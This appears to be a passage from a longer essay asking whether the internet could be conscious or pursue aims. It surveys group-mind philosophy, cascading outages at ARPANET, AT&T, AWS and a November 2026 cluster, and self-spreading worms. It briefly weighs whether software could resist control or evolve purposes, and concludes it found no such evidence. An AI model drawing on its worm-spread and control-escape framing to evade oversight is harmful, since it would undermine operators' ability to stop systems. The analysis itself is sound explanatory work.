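*If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) makes a better case for group minds that doesn't depend on phi. Materialists believe that a mind is nothing more than suitably organised matter. Most of them accept that rabbits are conscious, and that intelligent aliens would be too, however strange their bodies. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens that resemble woolly mammoths. They make friends, hold political office and love Shakespeare, but they have ten million insects inside them instead of neurons.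 If these aliens are conscious, one mind can consist of many separate animals, and if rabbits are too, a mind needn't be very clever. Schwitzgebel argues that the United States pursues goals and responds to threats at least as intelligently as a small mammal.

The United States also exchanges enough information to compare with a brain. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or about 10¹⁴ connections in total. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, whose eyes each have about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If one three-hundredth of what those cells receive counts as information from other people, it also has about 10¹⁴ connections.

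Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether he has shown that the United States is conscious or has only challenged materialists to find a good reason why it isn't. His argument doesn't transfer easily to the internet. He says a simple download, even at 10¹⁷ bits per second, presumably wouldn't produce consciousness, because the information has to serve coordinated, goal-directed behaviour. The United States counts its residents, watches for asteroids and sends its army round mountains, but it is difficult to name anything comparable that the internet does as a whole. When a ship's anchor cuts an undersea cable, routers reroute packets and a company sends people to repair the cable.

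The philosopher Fred Dretske objected to Schwitzgebel that a country's representations depend on the conscious states of others, just as a column of mercury represents the temperature only because we use it as a thermometer. Schwitzgebel answers that citizens are parts of the country, not outside users. Someone who thinks the internet has a mind can give the same answer only by counting people as parts of the internet, which is a return to Heylighen's idea of a global brain.

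David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that a country might lack consciousness because its abilities come mostly from its members' abilities and only slightly from how the members interact. Schwitzgebel replies that specialised subsystems in a rabbit's brain may also do most of the work of spotting a snake. That's a fair reply, but the division is unusually stark on the internet, where the people and computers at the edges do nearly all the work that takes intelligence and the network passes packets between them.

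In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), François Kammerer argues, roughly, that a group is not conscious if it acts as if it were only because its members consciously think about the group. Soldiers and diplomats, for example, think about the United States in order to do their jobs.

Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, calls Kammerer's argument the best defence he has seen of a principle against minds within minds. But he imagines a worker named Leo who monitors video for a conscious group. One day Leo is depressed and keeps working only because he thinks of the group. On Kammerer's principle, the group would apparently stop being conscious of what the video shows until Leo cheered up, even though its behaviour never changed.

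Kammerer's principle probably wouldn't exclude the internet, because hardly anyone needs to think about the internet as a whole to send an email. That exclusion isn't needed, though, because the internet doesn't act as if it were conscious.

### Group agents without feelings

A group could have aims without being conscious. Koch denies that countries and corporations feel anything, but he calls them group agents with real military and economic power. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit set conditions that don't mention feelings. A group agent needs shared representations of how things are, shared goals for how they should be, and a procedure for acting on them. A company with accounts, a profit target and a board that can close a factory qualifies, even if several directors privately disagree with a decision.

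The domain name system is the internet's best candidate for a shared representation. It is mostly consistent across the world, but it represents almost nothing except where to find things. Each network keeps its own table of routes, and the tables differ. The web contains far more information, but it includes claims both that vaccines are safe and that they are poison, and the internet has no mechanism for resolving such contradictions into a single belief.

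The networks that make up the internet don't pursue packet delivery in general, although it is the most obvious candidate for a shared goal. Routers do find another path when one fails, but network owners choose routes partly by price and contract, and block traffic they don't want. If an owner withdraws its network's announcements, the other networks remove it from their routing tables and don't try to restore it, which is not what we would expect from a system that aimed to keep everyone connected.

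The internet also has no procedure for deciding what it should do. Engineers meet in standards bodies to agree on protocols, and those bodies may well be group agents. But these bodies are organisations of people, and network owners can ignore their recommendations.

The internet's design didn't require a common purpose. The networks' owners needed to agree only on how to exchange packets, not on what the packets were for. The same rules apply to a ransom demand and to the email reporting it to the police. Unplanned effects can still spread across the whole network without a network-wide objective. Programs running on the internet can also have aims without the internet itself having any.

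### What would count as evidence of a network-wide aim

*Can the Internet cope with stress?* (2007) outlines an experiment in which researchers would stress the internet by disconnecting computers, then see whether it intentionally tried to dissuade users from doing so. Slow pages and failed lookups wouldn't by themselves show intent, because disconnecting computers can cause them anyway. The test also works only if an internet mind would want to protect itself. Animals generally do because natural selection removed those that didn't, but there has been only one internet, with no rivals or offspring for selection to act on.

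Evidence that the internet had an aim would be more convincing if it didn't depend on guessing what the internet wanted. Suppose several countries tried to retire an old protocol, but unrelated systems, such as billing software at one company and name lookups at another, began failing in ways that kept it in use. Engineers repaired these failures, and different ones appeared that also kept the protocol in use. If investigators could rule out a common supplier, a hidden operator and a single program that had spread to all the machines, the possibility of a network-wide aim would deserve serious attention.

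Nobody appears to have reported anything like this. Engel and Malone found growing interdependence, without any outcome that the machines were jointly protecting.

Perhaps we are badly placed to notice whether the internet has experiences or aims. Schwitzgebel warns that large things are hard to see from inside, and a neuron presumably has no idea that it is part of a person. This is a good reason not to be certain that the internet lacks experiences, but a weaker reason to fear hidden aims, because an aim that harmed people would have effects they might notice.

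Judged by the four questions, the internet as a whole fairly clearly doesn't want anything. It adapts its means when packets take a new route, but only through separate routers and networks following their own rules. People set the outcome, since engineers wrote the protocols and owners decide which traffic to carry. Individual operators can receive a complaint or a court order, but the internet as a whole has no way to register an objection. As for carrying on beyond its task, it runs day and night because its owners keep paying for electricity and repairs. If they stopped, the routers would shut down, and the protocols contain nothing that would make them seek other funding.

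## Outages and runaway automation in the network

A network can cause harm without having aims. Its machines react to messages from other machines, and a rule that works well for one machine can be disastrous when all of them follow it. Engineers have explained three such failures step by step, in the ARPANET, AT&T's telephone network and Amazon's cloud. These systems had little in common technically, but in all three the damage spread partly through features meant to make the system more reliable.

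### The ARPANET, October 1980

On 27 October 1980, the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, became unusable for several hours. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981) explains why.

Each router regularly sent out a status message listing its working connections and how long packets took to cross them. Every message carried a sequence number, which counted from 0 to 63 and then went back to 0, so that other routers could tell which message was the latest. A router that received a message compared the message's number with that of the last one it had accepted from the same source. If the new message was more recent, the router stored it and sent copies to all its neighbours. Otherwise, the router threw it away.

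Since the count starts again after 63, a higher number isn't always more recent. Message 2 is newer than message 62 if the count has just passed zero. The routers therefore treated message n as newer than message m if one of these conditions held:

(a) n > m and n − m ≤ 32

(b) n < m and m − n > 32

This normally worked well. A router could send at most 12 status messages a minute, and each one reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second, so any messages from one router that were in the network at the same time should have had close numbers. That day, however, the network contained messages 8, 40 and 44 from the same router at the same time.

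| Messages | Difference | Condition that applies | Newer message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 40 | 32 | (a), because 32 ≤ 32 | 40 |
| 40 and 44 | 4 | (a), because 4 ≤ 32 | 44 |
| 44 and 8 | 36 | (b), because 36 > 32 | 8 |

A router holding message 8 would replace it with 40, then 40 with 44, then 44 with 8 again, sending copies to all its neighbours each time. The routers soon used most of their processing time and memory on these three messages. They had no capacity left for the short test messages that neighbouring routers exchange to check the line between them, so they marked working lines as dead.

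The best clue to where the messages came from is their numbers. In binary, 44 is 101100, 40 is 101000 and 8 is 001000, so changing a single 1 to a 0 turns 44 into 40, and changing another turns 40 into 8. The messages were otherwise identical. Rosen concluded that only message 44 was real and that faulty hardware had damaged its number twice.

The network guarded against this with a checksum, a number calculated from each message's contents that stops matching if the contents change. But a router that had to resend a message rebuilt it from a table in its memory, and the engineers had decided that a problem that might arise once a year did not justify checking the table every time. The hardware could also detect this kind of damage, but they had turned that feature off because it gave too many false alarms, and every alarm halted a machine until somebody visited it.

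The engineers tried restarting some of the routers, but these failed again when they rejoined the network and their neighbours sent them the same three messages. Restarting every router at once would have ended the problem. In less than an hour the engineers worked out that they could more simply tell all the routers to ignore messages from router 50, which was the source of the trouble and already out of service. Delivering that instruction took several more hours because the engineers controlled the unstaffed routers through the network that had failed.

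They later changed "≤" to "<" in condition (a). Message 40 then no longer counts as newer than message 8, because it is exactly 32 ahead, and neither does message 44, which is 36 ahead. A router that accepts message 8 therefore keeps it, and the loop ends. Rosen warned that other failures of this type could still happen. He thought the underlying problem had little to do with routing, because any high-priority program that ran out of control could have kept the others from running in the same way.

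Nobody saw the hardware damage the number, so the diagnosis is an inference, but a very good one. Damaged memory explains why the three messages were identical and why their numbers differed by single binary digits, and router 50 and one of its neighbours were already having hardware faults. The engineers first suspected that router 50's clock was running far too fast, which would have explained how one router got through so many numbers, but not the identical messages or the pattern in their numbers.

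### AT&T, January 1990

On 15 January 1990, about half of AT&T's long-distance calls failed to connect for much of the afternoon and night, as Sims (1990) reported in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*. The network ran on 114 switches, which were large computers that routed calls. AT&T's official explanation, which Kemp (1990) circulated as *AT&T Crash Statement*, describes this sequence:

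1. A switch in New York had a minor hardware fault. It stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered, and it automatically notified the switches connected to it.
2. It recovered and began sending calls again. Another switch treated the first of these calls as a sign that New York was back, and started updating its records.
3. During that update, two more calls arrived from New York within a hundredth of a second of each other. A software flaw caused them to damage some data, and the processor handling them shut down to reset itself.
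4. A duplicate processor took over. It had the same flaw, and another closely spaced pair of calls shut it down too.
5. The same thing happened in other switches across the network, and the constant flow of calls kept setting it off again.

*Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) gives a fuller explanation of the spread from Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development. A switch that had crashed sent the same notice as New York had, recovered, and then sent out its own waiting calls, which crashed the switches connected to it. Seese's version needs only one badly timed call after the first, rather than the two in the official report. AT&T had introduced the flaw in mid-December, in an update to all the switches that was meant to improve how they handled faults. Under the old software, a recovered switch announced that it was working and the other switches double-checked.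 The new software skipped this step to save time.

*All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), a student paper, traces the flaw to one misplaced "break", an instruction in the programming language C that makes a program leave the block of code it is running. When a second message arrived too soon, the program should have left a small block and gone on to process the message. Instead, the "break" took it out of a much larger block, so it skipped the processing and overwrote data it still needed. Burke estimates that the failure blocked over 50 million calls in nine hours.

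AT&T had duplicated its processors so that one could fail safely, but the spares ran the same faulty program and so didn't help much. Its engineers finally stabilised the network by suspending signalling traffic on the backup links, which reduced how many messages reached the processors.

Many people thought hackers had caused the crash. Sterling writes in *The Hacker Crackdown* that police and telephone security staff had expected an attack on the system for years, and that this seemed to be the one they had feared. Gene Spafford, a Purdue computer scientist, reported in a reply to Neumann that a hacker had been calling journalists to claim that he and some friends were inside the New York switch at the time. Spafford thought this might be true.

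AT&T's engineers then reproduced the failure in a laboratory with the faulty program. This showed that the crash could spread across the country without an intruder, and nothing in the hacker's story refuted that. The test couldn't rule out an intruder in the New York switch, and at first AT&T didn't know why the equipment there had developed a fault.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a failure lasting more than 14 hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. It began with DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. Programs reach DynamoDB by looking up its address in the domain name system. The machines behind that address change often, so Amazon uses software to keep the records up to date.

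According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program, the Planner, regularly produces a new plan for the records. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies work independently, so that the records stay current even if one of them fails. That night two of them got in each other's way:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, which was true. It then began updating the records, but unusual delays held it up.
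2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record. Its check was now out of date, so it replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The faster Enactor, having finished, deleted all plans much older than its own. These included the old plan that had just gone into force.

DynamoDB's main address record was now empty. Programmers call this kind of bug a race condition, because the result depends on which of two programs gets to a step first. If the delayed Enactor had finished a little sooner or checked its plan again just before writing, the outage probably wouldn't have happened. The deletion also left all the Enactors unable to apply a new plan, so people had to repair the system by hand.

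Engineers found the problem within 50 minutes and had restored all the records by 2:25 in the morning, but the disruption continued for almost another 12 hours. Amazon's servers have to check in every few minutes with a management system that relies on DynamoDB, and many of their registrations lapsed while the database was unreachable. When it came back, so many servers needed to register again that registrations expired before the system could complete them, which added more work to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming requests and restart parts of the management system to clear the queue.

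Another safety feature, the automatic health checks, then made the outage worse. The checks began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived, so they reported failures in healthy machines. Software took these machines out of service, returned them when they passed the next check, and removed them again when they failed another. Engineers stopped this cycle by turning off the automatic removals. AWS later disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition.

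This account comes from Amazon, and outsiders can't check it against the company's logs. But anyone who looked up the address that night could have seen that it was missing, and the explanation is specific enough for other engineers to judge whether such a design would fail in this way. Amazon also blamed its own software, which a company mainly trying to protect its reputation would have had reason to avoid.

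### The outages of November 2026

Six major outages occurred within six days. Microsoft's email and its meeting software, Teams, failed on Thursday 12 November. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the United States the next day. On Monday, customers of the bank JPMorgan Chase had trouble reaching their accounts and moving money. That evening, Mullin suggested that superintelligence had caused the failures that had occurred by then. Apple had an outage on Tuesday, and Sunnucks reports in *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware* that United Airlines did too. Also on Tuesday, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the US government, lost the internal network on which it shares classified information.

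It was reasonable to suspect an attack. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is everything just broken?*, a traveller stuck in Chicago asked, "is this a cyberattack?" That month, the FBI had warned that criminals were using an AI tool to automate their break-ins. Officials and companies quickly denied that anyone had attacked them. Bri Frost of the security firm Cloud Range told Sunnucks that such denials usually come before the investigation is finished, which reduces trust even when they turn out to be right.

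#### The ground stop

The FAA's failure is the best documented of the six. Radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. In *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware* (2026), Lichtenberg reported that the ground stop lasted more than four hours and that airlines cancelled more than 14,000 flights that day and the next. A flood of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds caused the failure. A modern network would handle that rate easily, but some of the FAA's equipment was about 25 years old.

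The flood came from new routers made by Juniper Networks, which is owned by HPE. A contractor, L3Harris, was installing them as part of a modernisation programme. After the failure, technicians disabled one feature on about 60 of the new routers. By the following Tuesday, the FAA had stopped installing the routers, switched off those already running, and gone back to its old equipment.

Bryan Bedford, who heads the FAA, gave Congress a fuller explanation on 1 December, according to MPR News's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Technicians had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. They tried again on 13 November and had more trouble because the fibre-optic line had a fault. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* adds that the technician didn't know about the fault.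 Bedford said the technician eventually "forced it through". This set off a cascade on a backup copper line, and a flood of messages spread from there through the network.

KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says* reports that L3Harris instead attributes the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre made worse. HPE maintains that its routers worked as specified, according to TechRadar's *The US grounded all domestic flights for four hours*.

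All three have an interest in the answer. Bedford puts much of the blame on the contractor's technician, L3Harris points to the equipment, and HPE denies that the equipment was defective. The government also wants $50 billion from Congress to replace the old system. But the flood of messages itself is fairly certain, because the FAA and L3Harris agree that it overwhelmed the network even though they have every reason to contradict each other about whose fault it was.

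It is less clear who was to blame. A router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier also malfunctioned, and an incompatibility between routers might explain that, but a bad line in Arkansas doesn't obviously do so. Bedford's findings are preliminary, and FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that the FAA is still evaluating them.

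Bedford said shortly after the ground stop that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". The question was reasonable because three days earlier the FAA had expanded an AI tool for managing air traffic to the airspace of all 22 centres. The Transportation Secretary and the tool's supplier both denied that it was involved. Investigators had also traced the flood to particular routers, which is stronger evidence than the denials.

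#### The other five

| Organisation | Cause it gave | Support from anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A bug dating from July, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity | None reported |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | An FBI official traced it to a software release that day |
| United Airlines | A "technology-related issue" | None reported |
| Apple | An "internal update" | None reported |
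| NSA | Routine maintenance | The Director of National Intelligence and unnamed sources blamed urgent patching |

The only evidence for Microsoft's, United's and Apple's explanations is the companies' own statements. Microsoft did describe a mechanism, telling the Associated Press that an earlier network upgrade had contained a problem that surfaced only after a more recent change. United blamed a technology-related issue, which rules out almost nothing, since a cyberattack would also fit that description. The FBI official's statement gives Chase's explanation some support, although the official may only have been repeating what the bank had told the FBI.

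Unusually, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, who oversees the NSA, said more about its outage than the agency did. AI had helped to find two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. On 21 October the FBI, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency told organisations to repair the flaws immediately or take their systems offline. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* quotes Clayton as saying that some systems then failed to restart properly and that this was "what has happened at the NSA today". *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the network, that it seemed to be working again by 20 November.

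#### Rushed patches

*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a *Washington Sun* report in which three unnamed people said bank executives and the NSA had blamed that week's outages on software patches for flaws found by AI. Organisations had reportedly tried to install too many patches at once because they knew attackers had similar AI tools. Stanciuc's outlet had not independently verified the report.

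The number of software patches has risen sharply. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 vulnerabilities, compared with about 170 a year earlier. In The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security explained that speed is dangerous because emergency patches go into essential systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. Waiting is also dangerous, but more so for some flaws than others. Attackers were known to have used 1,363 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities made public in 2026, or about 1.4%.

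Still, patches explain fewer of the week's outages than some headlines suggested. The evidence for patching is good in the NSA's case, though Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, said only that she "suspected" it, as Singh reported in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*. Chase's software release and Apple's internal update might have contained security patches, but neither company has said so. Microsoft blamed a bug from July and a capacity upgrade, which doesn't sound like a rushed repair, and the FAA's trouble came from new hardware. United hasn't said enough to tell.

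If patches did cause some of these failures, AI contributed by finding mistakes faster than people could safely repair them. Forlini (2026) fairly calls this "a failure of implementation". AI may also have written some of the faulty code. Eugene-Patrice Nkomba, a consultant with experience in federal cybersecurity, told Sunnucks that outsiders usually can't tell, because companies rarely disclose it.

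### Does a cluster need a common cause?

Whether six big failures in less than a week are too many for coincidence depends on how often such failures normally happen.

Suppose that major outages happen independently of each other, at an average rate of λ a week. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent events, then gives the probability of six or more in one week:

P(6 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24 + λ⁵/120)

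If λ is 2, the bracket comes to 7.267 and e^(−2) is 0.1353, so the probability is 1 − 0.983, or about 0.017. If the failures were unconnected, a week like this would happen about once every 60 weeks. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate of two failures a week.

| Average outages a week | Chance of six or more in a week | How often to expect such a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | Once in about 32 years |
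| 2 | 1.7% | Once in about 60 weeks |
| 3 | 8.4% | Once in about 12 weeks |

There is no agreed count of major outages, so the true rate has to be estimated. AWS publishes a list of its worst failures, which includes seven between August 2019 and October 2025, or slightly more than one a year. Between 90 and 100 organisations with a similar record would together produce two a week. That is believable, given how many banks, airlines, government agencies and technology companies would make the national news if they failed.

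The calculation probably makes the cluster look rarer than it was. People noticed the outages first and chose the week afterwards, and a run of six could have begun on any day. Journalists also look harder for outages once two big ones have happened. United's failure might have been a minor story in a quieter month.

On the other hand, counting all six outages equally treats a nationwide ground stop as no worse than the others. The country had only two other such stops in the past 25 years, after the attacks of September 2001 and during a computer failure in January 2023. A week with six ordinary outages should be much more common than a week with five and a ground stop. But almost any week looks extraordinary if we describe it in enough detail afterwards, so the rarity of this week doesn't help much either.

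Even strong evidence that the failures were connected wouldn't show that anyone had planned them. If a wave of urgent patches raised the average number of outages from two a week to three, a week with six would become about five times as likely, even though no organisation's failure had caused another's. Micah Manzano, who runs an AI software company, pointed out to Sunnucks that airlines, banks and agencies depend on the same few suppliers, so one bad update can appear as several separate failures.

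Investigators need evidence from inside the systems to choose between these explanations. They could look for the same update on all the failed machines, a shared supplier or signs of the same intruder. Clayton told Congress on 18 November that the outages seemed to be separate. Several investigations were unfinished at the time, but nothing made public since contradicts him.

### Applying the four questions

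The ARPANET showed no sign of adapting its means. It undid the engineers' repairs only by sending the restarted routers the same three messages, and when the engineers blocked messages from router 50, the loop ended and nothing replaced it. Amazon's delayed Enactor also just retried the same update when something blocked it. Amazon's systems could move work away from machines that seemed to have failed, which is a limited kind of adaptation, but engineers had written that response in advance.

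The individual programs were working towards goals people had set, such as current route information, quick recovery and up-to-date addresses, but nobody had chosen the combined result and no program was working towards it. Automated trading programs can similarly make prices plunge by reacting to each other's sales.

The ARPANET's routers obeyed a new instruction once it reached them, but that took hours because the failure had blocked the only route for sending it. Similarly, Amazon's customers couldn't open support requests for almost three hours because a faulty account system wrongly turned them away. These cases are good evidence that we can lose control of a machine simply because our messages don't reach it. They provide no evidence of a machine resisting control, since Amazon's automation stopped when engineers disabled it and the FAA could switch off its routers.

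In all three of the older failures, the activity continued long after it had stopped being useful to anyone. Rosen thought the ARPANET's messages would have circulated indefinitely. But none of these systems found new ways to continue, so they were more like the boulder that keeps rolling than an agent that refuses to stop.

For most of the November outages, the published explanations lack the detail to answer all four questions; only the FAA's has enough. The flood did not start again after technicians disabled the feature on the new routers, and air travel was returning to normal by Sunday afternoon. If the flood had restarted by another route, investigators would have had a reason to look for something steering it.

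## Worms: software that spreads by itself

The three messages that disabled the ARPANET multiplied because the routers' rules required them to pass on copies, whereas a worm contains its own copying instructions. A worm can also run independently, unlike a virus, which attaches itself to another program and runs only when that program does, as Spafford explains in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991).

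### The growth equation

A machine infected by one of the fastest worms picks addresses at random and sends each one data that exploits a particular vulnerability. If the machine at an address has that vulnerability, it starts running a copy of the worm and does the same.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, describe the result with an equation that biologists also use for epidemics:

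di/dt = K · i(1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected. K, the contact rate, is the number of new victims that one infected machine finds per unit of time at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still clean. The factor (1 − i) accounts for the growing share of hits that land on machines the worm has already infected. Once it has infected three-quarters of the vulnerable machines, three out of four that it finds are already infected. The equation assumes that K is constant and the same for every machine, and that nobody repairs any machines during the outbreak.

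At first the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2 / K units of time, or about 0.69 / K. Growth then slows as fewer vulnerable machines are left to infect.

Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, was the fastest worm anyone had seen. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that it doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, give or take a second. That makes K about 0.08 a second. If the worm started on one machine out of 75,000, it would reach half of them after

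t = ln(74,999) / K = 11.2 / 0.0815 ≈ 138 seconds

or about 2.3 minutes.

We can check K using the worm's scanning rate. An infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second on average, out of roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses, and at least 75,000 of those belonged to vulnerable machines. Each infected machine therefore found about 4,000 × 75,000 / 4.3 billion, or 0.07, victims a second, which gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds. The two estimates agree fairly well.

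| | Equation | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Half the vulnerable machines infected | 2.3 minutes | No direct measurement |
| 90% infected | 2.7 minutes | Within 10 minutes |
| Addresses tried per second at the peak, by all copies | 300 million | 55 million |

The second row is weak evidence of a slowdown, because "within 10 minutes" is only an upper limit. Moore and colleagues think the worm reached most of its victims in the first few minutes, but they couldn't time this precisely. The third row is much better evidence. If every copy had kept its early pace, 75,000 copies would have tried 300 million addresses a second, but their actual rate was less than a fifth of that.

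Slammer slowed its own spread. The whole worm fitted into a single packet and didn't need to wait for a reply, so each infected machine sent copies as fast as its connection allowed. Later copies had to share the same lines with earlier ones, and some networks collapsed under the load. In the equation, this means K fell during the outbreak.

The equation works better for Code Red, a slower worm that spread in July 2001. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each machine it contacted, so it put less strain on the lines. Staniford and colleagues found that K = 1.8 an hour fitted its spread, which means doubling about every 23 minutes. At that rate, the worm should take 7.1 hours to spread from one machine to half of 359,000. The fast-spreading version appeared at about 10:00 UTC, and their fit puts the halfway point just before 17:00.

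When Code Red returned on 1 August, K was only about 0.7. The program hadn't changed, so K was probably lower because there were fewer vulnerable machines left to find. Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had repaired slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in the 11 days between outbreaks.

### When the copying does the damage

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first worm to cause widespread trouble on the internet. According to the Second Circuit's judgment on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor the security of computer networks was, and meant the worm to spread widely without interfering with anybody's work. Spafford, writing before the trial, thought people were too quick to assume a harmless motive. But he agreed that the program contained nothing designed to destroy data, and that its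 author could easily have added code to do so.

Morris knew that several copies on one machine would slow it down, so he had the worm check whether a copy was already there. He expected administrators to protect their machines by making them falsely report that they had a copy. He therefore programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven.

One in seven was far too often, because machines received many more infection attempts than Morris had expected. One machine at the University of Chicago logged over 225 in a single night. Had they all succeeded, about 32 would have produced a copy that ignored all the others. Copies that were due to quit made things worse, because they spent some time guessing passwords first, according to Spafford, who analysed the code.

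Morris soon realised what was happening, and a friend at Harvard posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm. The network was so clogged that the message took more than a day to get through. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and elsewhere analysed the worm and published fixes. The simplest was to create a directory named "sh" in the place where the worm put its files. The worm affected less than 5% of the machines on the internet, for less than a few days, but the Second Circuit put the cost of dealing with it at $200 to more than $53,000 per site. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

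Slammer also carried no destructive code, but its traffic cut off whole sites and crashed network equipment. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists failures of emergency-call terminals in Bellevue, Washington, and of part of Bank of America's cash machine network. Nobody knows who wrote Slammer or why. Many sites began blocking its packets within an hour, which relieved their networks but came far too late to limit the infection. Microsoft had published a fix six months before the worm appeared.

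Welchia, which appeared in August 2003, is the clearest example of a worm written with good intentions, judging by its code. Another worm, Blaster, was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Welchia entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's repair and restarted the machine. But it sent so many test messages to find other machines that it overloaded networks, including those of Air Canada and the US Navy and Marine Corps. Its anonymous author had programmed it to delete itself when the year changed to 2004. Even if it had caused no congestion, a hospital or an airline might well have objected to a stranger restarting its computers.

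### Worms that missed or outran their targets

Code Red's author wanted infected machines to spread the worm until the 19th of each month and then flood the White House website with traffic until the 28th. The first version spread slowly because every copy started its random number generator from the same number and so tried the same addresses in the same order. A second version corrected this. Moore, Shannon and claffy found in *Code-Red* (2002) that it infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

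The White House avoided the flood by moving its site to another address. The worm mainly harmed people who had nothing to do with the White House, many of them home users and small businesses. Even routers and printers that it couldn't infect crashed or restarted when it tried to infect them. Moore and his co-authors cite an estimate that recovering from Code Red and an unrelated successor, Code Red II, cost $2.6 billion.

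The built-in timetable stopped the spread at midnight UTC on 19 July, except on some machines that had the wrong date. The worm kept spreading from those and was able to start the August outbreak.

Stuxnet, which a Belarusian security company discovered in 2010, was far more selective. Its makers wanted to damage the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither country has acknowledged it. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges' motors while showing the operators normal readings, but only if it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. On other machines it did little except try to spread.

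Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* estimated that Stuxnet had reached about 100,000 machines by September 2010, around 60% of them in Iran. Its makers had apparently tried to contain it. A copy on a USB stick was supposed to erase itself after infecting three computers, and the worm was set to stop on 24 June 2012. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that American officials blamed a programming error for the escape. Symantec's evidence suggests instead that the worm escaped because of how it was delivered. The dossier traced the infections it studied to five organisations in Iran, so the attackers seem to have released the worm outside Natanz and relied on it to spread from these suppliers into the closed site. It could spread from them to other computers in the same way.

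In May 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted people's files and demanded about $300 to restore them. It spread to more than 200,000 computers using an attack method that had leaked from the NSA, and it disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Its makers presumably wanted money, but victims paid only around $140,000 in the first few months. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

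A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, accidentally stopped most of the outbreak on the first day. He noticed that the worm tried to contact a website with a long, meaningless name that nobody had registered, and he bought the name so that he could count the infections. The worm was written to quit if that site answered. This check was probably meant to keep researchers from studying the worm. Hutchins guessed that its makers wanted it to recognise the isolated machines that researchers use, some of which answer every request.

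NotPetya followed six weeks later. It also displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the files, so its purpose was evidently sabotage. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence. The attackers had hidden the program in an update to Ukrainian tax software. It reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices, then spread through their internal networks using passwords it found in the memory of infected machines. We don't know whether the attackers wanted this wider damage or didn't care about it, although the worm also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft.

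NotPetya largely stopped spreading on its own, because it searched mainly within local networks and soon disabled the machines it was running on. Researchers found that a file with the right name, like the directory that stopped Morris's worm, would prevent NotPetya from encrypting a machine, but most victims had already lost their data.

The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage is $10 billion. In *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), the journalist Andy Greenberg attributes this figure to a White House assessment, which Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to him. The government hasn't published the calculation. Greenberg also lists losses for six companies that total about $2.3 billion, including $870 million at the drug maker Merck and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. Thousands of other victims would have to account for the remaining three-quarters, which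 is possible, but $10 billion is best treated as an informed official guess.

### Could worms acquire purposes by natural selection?

People wrote all these worms. But if natural selection can produce aims in living things that nobody designed, such as a bacterium that swims towards sugar, perhaps it could also produce them in self-copying software.

Natural selection needs three things:

1. Variation: the copies differ from each other.
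2. Inheritance: each copy passes its differences on to its own copies.
3. Selection: some of the differences affect how many copies survive.

Worms clearly have inheritance, and they face strong selection because people constantly delete them. They also compete with each other. Staniford and colleagues found that Code Red II held back the original Code Red in August 2001, when both were targeting the same machines. But worms mostly lack useful variation, because networks detect and discard most damaged packets, and a random change to an ordinary program usually breaks it.

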